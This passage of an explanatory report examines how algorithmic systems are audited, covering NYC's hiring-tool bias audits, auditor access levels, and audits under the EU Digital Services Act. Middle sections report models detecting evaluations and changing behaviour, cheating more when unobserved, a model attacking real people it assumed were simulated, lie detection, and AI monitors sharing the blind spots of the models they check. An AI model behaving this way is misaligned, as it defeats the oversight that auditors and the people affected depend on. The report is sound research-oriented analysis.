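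The second claim is stronger because the auditors were describing what their own clients did. Their estimate of the whole market is less certain, since they see only the tools they are hired to test and they benefit from demand for testing. In one documented case that may fit the pattern, an employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and took it down before the Cornell search began. The employer didn't reply to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

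Pooling records can also produce such good results, even if employers hid nothing, because it can conceal jobs with low ratios. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of the pattern comes from pooling and how much from missing reports. Either way, the figures probably make the city's hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The department that enforces the law could have investigated employers that published nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. They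 also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits.

The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period (Hoodline, 2026), partly because complaints got lost. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

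A working telephone line would solve only part of this problem. Applicants who receive no notice may not know that software rejected them. Even those who suspect it can't see how much weight the employer gave the score, which determines whether the law applies.

The department had identified one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible violations, though nobody has established that all 17 were real. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results. The comparison shows that the department checked published reports poorly. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, it does not cover the much larger number of employers that had published none.

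The Comptroller also found that the department had made little use of the city's technology office, which was available to help it judge the tools, and had seldom looked for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This is weak reassurance, because most complaints would not have reached the department. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools.

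However, the department refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account of the refusals gives employers less reason to expect it.

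### Enforcement since the audit

Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026. He previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that it now has a research and analytics division. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In a speech before an October council hearing on AI, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

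These changes address the shortage of money and expertise that the department had cited. Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would mean investigating employers that have published nothing, which a larger budget does not guarantee. Hoodline also describes a council bill for a city office that would take online complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. Like the existing system, the office would depend partly on applicants noticing that something is wrong.

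### What the duty to audit achieved

Local Law 144 created a market for bias audits and made some figures public. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer kept its tools out of New York, which is some evidence for this. But nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows how many employers use these tools or what the unpublished audits contain.

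The main cause is the definition of a covered tool, which lets an employer avoid the audit by deciding that the score is not the most important factor in its hiring. An outsider cannot easily prove otherwise. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that reduces data about an applicant to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They also want employers to file their reports in one public register. With both changes, the city could compare the register with vendors' customer lists, and a missing report would be good evidence of a violation.

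They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be arbitrary. A minimum would stop employers from complying merely by publishing a bad result. But it would also give them another reason to claim that the law does not apply to them, so it would do little good unless the city first closed that loophole.

A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to tell applicants about a hiring tool but not to audit it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a legal reason to test their tools, which New York's law does not, but applicants may never see the results unless they sue.

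## What auditors can see and test

New York's rules specify which ratios the auditor must calculate but not what the vendor must show the auditor. A table of past applicants' sex, race and scores is enough to calculate them. The auditor needs more access to find out why women scored lower, or how the tool would treat a kind of applicant it has not yet scored, and the company under audit usually decides how much to give.

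### Degrees of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With **black-box access**, the auditor can submit inputs to the product and read the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal values, such as the probability a language model gave each word before choosing one.
- With **white-box access**, the auditor has the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can retrain it as an experiment.
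- **Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documents, the company's own test results, and help from its staff.

For the hiring tool, each kind of access answers a different question.

| Access | What the auditor could do | Question it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name | Does the name change the recommendation? | Why it does, and what untested applications would trigger |
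| Grey-box | See the exact score behind each "reject" | How far below the pass mark were the rejected women? | What in the application lowered the score |
| White-box | Examine the values inside the model as it reads an application | Does the model work out an applicant's sex from other details? | Who chose the training data, and why |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training records and interview the engineers | Did the vendor know that career breaks lowered scores, and what did it do? | How the finished tool behaves |

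Northeastern's auditors had pymetrics' code, so they could confirm that its models did not take sex or race as inputs. Querying the models without seeing the code would have given them only weak evidence of this.

Documents are of limited use without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with nothing. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He exaggerates, but an engineer can quickly tell an auditor which folder holds a failed test. Evaluators embedded in a company would have this contact every day, though Chiodo fears they would become too friendly with the staff to criticise them.

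### The case against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a product will miss important faults. The auditor can't try every possible input and has to guess which ones matter, but the worst failures often come from inputs nobody would think of. With access to the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, and search in that direction.

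A query-only auditor also cannot test the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the model might comply if the filter failed. White-box access also lets the auditor retrain the model on a small number of harmful examples, which can bring back abilities the developer tried to remove. This matters if customers can retrain the model or somebody steals the weights.

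The paper's example of flattery shows how internal evidence could support a stronger conclusion. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. If the auditor can only query the chatbot, the strongest evidence against flattery is a set of conversations that contain none. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal values differ at all between conservative and liberal users. If they don't, the model can't be tailoring its answers to users' politics.

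Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. An auditor who has read the company's own test results can concentrate on what the company did not test. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. The authors concede that methods for interpreting a model's internal values are imperfect, and that black-box attacks on language models can compete with white-box ones. Their evidence supports the claim that querying a model cannot reveal some faults, but it does not show that every audit needs access to the model's weights.

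*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit should include queries at a minimum. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, whereas documents only describe it, and they work on any kind of model. This position is compatible with the view that queries alone may not be enough. A hiring audit would be incomplete without queries or real results, and it might still be incomplete with only those.

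### Companies' objections and the proposed remedies

Companies resist deeper access because a leak could reveal trade secrets to rivals, expose personal data or let someone misuse a dangerous model. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Withholding the weights does not remove the risk, because outsiders can use ordinary queries to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of a model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

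Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards:

- **Remote analysis.** The auditor runs white-box tests on the company's servers through an interface that does not allow copying of the weights. Alternatively, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and then submits them to run on the real ones.
- **Secure rooms.** Auditors work at the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.
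- **Enforceable duties.** Contracts and laws penalise auditors who leak secrets or have conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

An auditor analyzing a model remotely could reconstruct its weights from some combinations of internal values. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle the disputes. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

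These safeguards deal with the objection about leaks fairly well. They give the auditor less reason to trust the evidence, because an auditor who sends tests to the company's servers has to trust that the company ran them on the right model. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, which would let an employer tell an audit based on a few hundred queries from one based on the code.

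### How many tests are enough

Suppose the hiring tool makes a gross error once in every 1,000 applications, for example by reading "2019" as an applicant's age. Each test has a 99.9% chance of missing the error, so the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor needs that product to fall to 0.05:

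n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

| Independent tests | Chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

To estimate how many tests would give a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, an auditor can divide 3 by the error rate. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 applications, that is about 300,000 tests. After 3,000 tests without an error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If 500,000 people apply through the tool each year, there could still be up to about 500 gross errors a year.

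The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real applications. An auditor who makes 100 small changes to each of 30 CVs has run 3,000 tests but has learned about only 30 people. The auditor must also recognise the errors. If the people checking the outputs notice only half of them, the auditor needs 6,000 tests. If the error occurs only in applications from people with two nationalities, and the sample contains none, more tests of the same kind will never reveal it. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee a system's behaviour without further assumptions.

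Comparing two groups takes large samples as well. If the tool selects 40% of men and 32% of women from 100 applicants of each sex, the margin of error on the eight-point gap is about 13 points, so the true gap could be zero. The margin falls to about six points with 500 of each sex and about three with 2,000.

### When data or computing can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested how far more data and more computing power can make up for less access. They treat an auditor as a small neural network, which they call a probe. It receives whatever the auditor may see of the audited model and produces an answer, such as an estimate of how biased the model is. Their method is as follows:

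1. Choose an audit task and a measure of success.
2. Build models for which the right answer is known, so that the probe can learn from some and face a test on others.
3. Vary three resources: how much of the model the probe sees, how many queries it gets, and how large the probe is.
4. Train a probe at every combination of the three, try several designs, and keep the best score.
5. Draw lines through the combinations that achieve the same score.

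If one line joins a combination of much access and little data to one of little access and much data, an auditor can trade access for data or data for access. The researchers ran three experiments.

**Measuring bias.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries, up to 100 per estimate, cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 unless the probe was too small. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees.

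**Detecting false answers.** In this test, the probe had to classify whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small models, a probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised this by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

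**Detecting lies.** The third experiment used four full-sized language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A hidden instruction directed them to answer some true-or-false questions deceptively; their makers had not trained them to lie. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| What the probe saw | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
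| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using one internal layer with 100 conversations gave better results than using 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The averages hide differences between models. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing layers.

The lie detector was much worse at detecting kinds of lies it had not trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it scored about 0.5 on two of the models. More training data usually lowered its scores on unfamiliar lies slightly, probably because the detector learned details of the one kind of lie it had seen.

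For a bias audit of the hiring tool, the employer should ask for more applicant records before asking for the weights. If the employer suspects that the vendor is supplying false results, it can't find out from final recommendations alone, however many it has. The exact numbers will not apply to a real audit, because the bias experiment used tiny models with five inputs each, the charts show the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor has no answer key to train on. Auditors might also learn more from the same access by using better methods than these probes.

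### Products that behave differently under examination

All of these calculations assume that the product behaves the same way in the audit as in use, but it may not, for ordinary reasons. The vendor may give the auditor a newer version than its customers have, or a test copy without their settings. Test applications may be tidier than real ones. A language model may also behave differently because it can detect signs of a test in the wording or setting.

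The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

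A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to distinguish suspicion from changed behavior by reading the model's internals, which requires white-box access. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, so readers can't tell which way to correct the results.

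Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which a related Anthropic model cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. The previous version hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. Behaving better when tested would make audits too favourable. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, however, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description of the purpose made its results worse.

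Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model reckless. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

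### Models that adapt to the user

An auditor's name may affect the results too. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of whether models change their answers according to who seems to be asking. They tested Anthropic's Claude models with 280 user identities, 70 each of well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared in an email address and a short memory file, and had nothing to do with the tasks. Claude had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline requests.

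The changes were small on average. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some individual names had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than an ordinary user's. It treated borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender, a well-known critic of AI, as suspicious 14 percentage points more often than an ordinary user's.

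The team then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two reported lower confidence than for ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Reading the models' reasoning would rarely reveal this to an auditor, because the Claude models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of the main trials. Older models mentioned it more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases, compared with under 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models.

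These findings suggest that a well-known safety researcher testing a chatbot under their own name may get slightly different answers from those a member of the public would get. Tests with invented users could miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity. The team calls the behaviour it observed "not obviously harmful" in the situations it tested, and the findings don't show a model hiding a fault from an auditor.

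Auditors disagree about the remedy. AISI has built a tool that makes test settings look more like real use. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect an observer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Chiodo is right about audits of products already in use, and Steinhardt is right about audits before release. Records of real applicants are the best evidence of how the hiring tool has treated people, but an auditor who must report before the first sale has none.

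### Auditors with the same blind spots

Auditors increasingly use AI to read logs and judge outputs, since no person can check 300,000 of them. If the auditor's AI is built on the same model as the product, it may miss the product's faults. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who trained one language model to fixate on Italian food and another on military submarines. They then built a checker from each to report what was going on inside a model. Each checker tended to overlook its own model's fixation but caught the other model's.

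The cost of such overlap can be calculated. Let reviewer A miss a fault with probability *pA* and reviewer B with probability *pB*, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The chance that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√[pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB)]

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, where 0.09 is the variance of each reviewer's misses (0.1 × 0.9). Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer misses 100. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, while a correlated one would catch 45.

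Hiring more reviewers of the same kind helps little. A group of *n* reviewers is worth about n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than two. Using different suppliers does not fully solve the problem. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

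### A graded scale of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. Its protocol, for AI agents and for audits that use them, gives three grades, each from 0 to 3.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls the auditor** | The auditee reviews itself | Another team with the same bosses | An outside firm that the auditee hires and pays | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
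| **Shared technology** | Same model family and tools | Another version of the model, with some shared tools | Another model family, supplier and tools | No shared AI component, or a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat |
| **Source of the evidence** | The AI system's own account | Logs that its provider could alter | Signed logs with an outside witness, so later changes show | Records from secured hardware, so the provider cannot invent them unnoticed |

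The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weak point is enough to produce an undeserved clean report. Suppose the hiring vendor pays an outside firm (2), which checks the tool's written assessments with an AI from the same model family (0), using the vendor's ordinary logs (1). The audit's overall grade is 0. Switching to another supplier's model would raise it to 1, and also using signed logs would raise it to 2, the highest grade possible while the vendor is paying. If the vendor refuses to say which model it licenses, the grade for shared technology cannot exceed 1.

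Authentic evidence may still be incomplete. A signed log of everyone who finished an application contains no evidence about people who gave up, so the protocol also requires each record to state what it covers and leaves out. A named person has to sign the conclusion.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what share of the faults the auditee missed each arrangement would find and report. For the type of fault it handled worst, an outside firm using the auditee's own model family with tamper-evident logs would find and report 8.9%. An internal team with different technology and the best evidence would find and report 51.6%. These figures depend on assumptions they chose, chiefly that when an AI auditor from the same family misses a fault, 90% of the time it does so for a reason it shares with the auditee. The fixation experiment makes shared blind spots credible but does not show that they are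 that large.

Their results also show a flaw in the scale, because the internal team gets an overall grade of 1 but outperforms an arrangement that gets a 2 on every measure and finds 45.8%. The three separate grades are therefore more useful to an employer than the overall grade. New York's definition of an independent auditor covers only the first of the three, so an auditor could meet it while using the vendor's model to check the vendor's logs.

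## Repeat audits and what follows a finding

Even an auditor with full access and no ties to the vendor can describe only the versions examined, over a limited period. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their behaviour. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true.

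Suppose the last report on the hiring tool concluded that version 3 met the 0.8 criterion for warehouse jobs. The auditor could have listed the changes that would void that conclusion in the same report.

| Change | What happens to the last report |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the scoring model | Void until someone recalculates the selection rates |
| The larger developer updates the language model that the vendor licenses | Void, unless a repeat of earlier tests gives the same scores |
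| An employer raises its pass mark | Void for that employer's selection rates |
| An employer starts using the tool for office jobs | Still valid for warehouse jobs, but silent on office jobs |
| A recruitment campaign brings in many more older women | Doubtful, because the audited applicants no longer resemble the current ones |
| A new law requires equal treatment by age | Still true, but no longer enough to show compliance |
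| The vendor changes the colours on the recruiter's screen | Unaffected |

The licensed model is the hardest of these to monitor, since it can change without the vendor's engineers doing anything. The vendor could require a fixed version in its contract. It could also run the same few hundred stored applications through the tool every night and check whether any scores have changed.

### Yearly, triggered and continuous checks

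A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but it is a poor way to catch new faults. A fault that appears at a random time between audits will, on average, appear six months before the next one. If the vendor retrains its model every month and the auditor tests one version a year, eleven of the year's twelve versions go untested. Even AIUC-1's quarterly tests would miss most of the versions.

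An audit triggered by a release or an incident happens closer in time to the change, but someone has to decide which changes require one. The vendor usually knows about a change first and has a reason to call it minor. Online platforms have the same problem under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess the risks of a new function before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the first auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed. For the hiring tool, a trigger that doesn't depend on the vendor's judgment would work better, such as any retraining, or any update that moves more than 1% of the stored applications across the pass mark.

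Continuous monitoring uses software to repeat a measurement automatically, for instance by calculating women's and men's selection rates every month. This is quick and cheap, but it produces false alarms. Software that compares the rates in six job groups every month makes 72 comparisons a year. At the usual 5% significance level, three or four of them would raise an alarm even if the tool treated men and women identically. The software also measures only what somebody programmed it to measure, and a vendor that runs the software can change it.

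Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic examinations of governance and safety culture, reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An employer could ask for a cheaper version with a yearly audit, a new test after each retraining, and monthly selection rates sent to the employer and the auditor as well as the vendor.

### The duty to audit under the Digital Services Act

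The Digital Services Act relies mainly on yearly audits. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and cover the systems that recommend content and target advertisements. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of audited services in August 2026. The first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so the first reports on these three are due around December 2027.

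The Act's article on audits, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, makes the platform pay for the audit and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. It also restricts who may do the work:

- The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
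- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Each audited period must begin where the last one ended, so that no month goes unaudited. The platform checks that the firm is independent before hiring it, and the firm that audits the platform's accounts is not excluded. Privately testing the platform's content moderation counts as a non-audit service, so a firm that has done this must wait 12 months before auditing the platform.

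The platform also supplies the benchmarks for judging its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Deloitte, which performs these audits, noted that the Commission had removed from the final rules any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. Platforms and audit firms had asked for that removal. An auditor who considers a benchmark too weak can still pass the platform and add a remark.

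For each obligation, the auditor concludes with reasonable assurance that the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends corrections and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an "implementation report" that sets out what it will do. It may refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, platforms must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, though they can remove confidential material. The following year's auditor checks whether the platform met its duties after the previous audit. If the same firm does both audits,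 it has to explain how it kept its assessment objective.

### Results of the first two rounds

Platforms published the first set of audits in late 2024 and the second a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two sets. KPMG performs some of these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
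| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Share of conclusions on single obligations that were negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are not very informative, because a single failure makes the opinion negative. If a platform has 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. For recommendation systems, 13% to 25% of conclusions were negative in 2024, depending on the duty, and none were in 2025. Auditors still found that many platforms did not explain how their systems weigh factors. Publicly searchable advertising archives also improved.

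Other results got worse. When someone reports illegal content, a platform must promptly tell them its decision and how to challenge it. Negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia, the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Temu and XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025.

The fall from 11% to 6% may also overstate the improvement. The percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so they are lower when an auditor declines to judge something that a stricter auditor would have failed. The second round also included four services that the first did not.

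### X changes its auditor

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY's clients included Google Search, YouTube and Facebook. FTI Consulting audited X and was the only firm to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or children. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X also said it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the written assessment.

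The Commission was already investigating X on these duties. A trade group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. On that basis, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok disclaimed an opinion on systemic risks in 2024. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. According to Albert, the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the Act allows such disclaimers, and the Commission had not addressed the question.

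X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Albert considers the investigation a weak excuse for ignoring the findings. X then hired BDO, another member of the trade group, whose audit contained no negative conclusion on any obligation and reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation. The Act's ten-year limit ends long relationships between platforms and auditors, but it does not stop a platform from dropping a critical auditor after one year. X's change of auditor alone does not prove a motive, and AliExpress also changed auditors.

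Auditors also disagree about how an open investigation should affect the overall opinion. KPMG reports that X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. The treatment of X is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rules, which make an overall opinion negative when the auditor has reached a negative conclusion on at least one obligation.

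### Documents or behaviour

Critics have objected more to the auditors' methods than to their disclaimers. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three matters: how the platforms explain their recommendations, whether they target advertisements at children, and whether they use sensitive personal data to choose advertisements. The auditors used inconsistent methods and had little technical depth. They followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, and relied on inspecting records, interviewing managers and watching or repeating procedures. Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit accounts and approval procedures, which change little from month to month, but not recommendation systems, which respond to each user and keep changing.

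They also warn against relying on what the platform says about itself. An earlier study found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checks only that an explanation exists would pass the platform despite these false explanations. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create artificial users, including some who appear to be children, and record which advertisements they receive.

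The Commission's rules allow such experiments. Their introduction says that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, and mentions data scraping and simulated environments. But the binding text always requires tests only of the platform's internal controls. It requires tests of the algorithm itself only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary, so an auditor satisfied with the paperwork can skip them.

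Auditors have a partial defence because the law sets no evidence threshold and does not define terms such as "plain and intelligible language". KPMG says the many positive conclusions with comments on systemic risk show that auditors and platforms need more guidance. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid standards would fit some platforms badly. But legal uncertainty does not explain why an auditor would not check TikTok's explanations against what its users had done.

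### The third round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the reports available on 1 December, when some were still missing. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, so the standard has changed since the first audits, even for unchanged products.

Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument and judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeat audit kept the finding from lapsing, but the company has not made the change.

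Two days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described a similar failure to act. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements in its own yearly assessments of Facebook and Instagram, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the first four assessments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither assessed the risk adequately nor taken effective measures against it, though Meta can still contest these findings. They concern the same duties on which the auditors of Facebook and Instagram had disclaimed an opinion in the first audit, in 2024.

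Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared platforms' risk reports from 2024 and 2025. It found no meaningful change in how the platforms deal with threats to elections and public debate, although it had published recommendations in between.

### What makes a company correct a problem

A platform that rejects its auditor's advice mainly has to explain why. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only after the Commission finds a breach itself, which can take years. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, after an investigation that began in 2023.

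Bad publicity can work faster. In *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's sex from photographs. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. *Gender Shades* named the companies and reported error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and more than 20% for darker-skinned women. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

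| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

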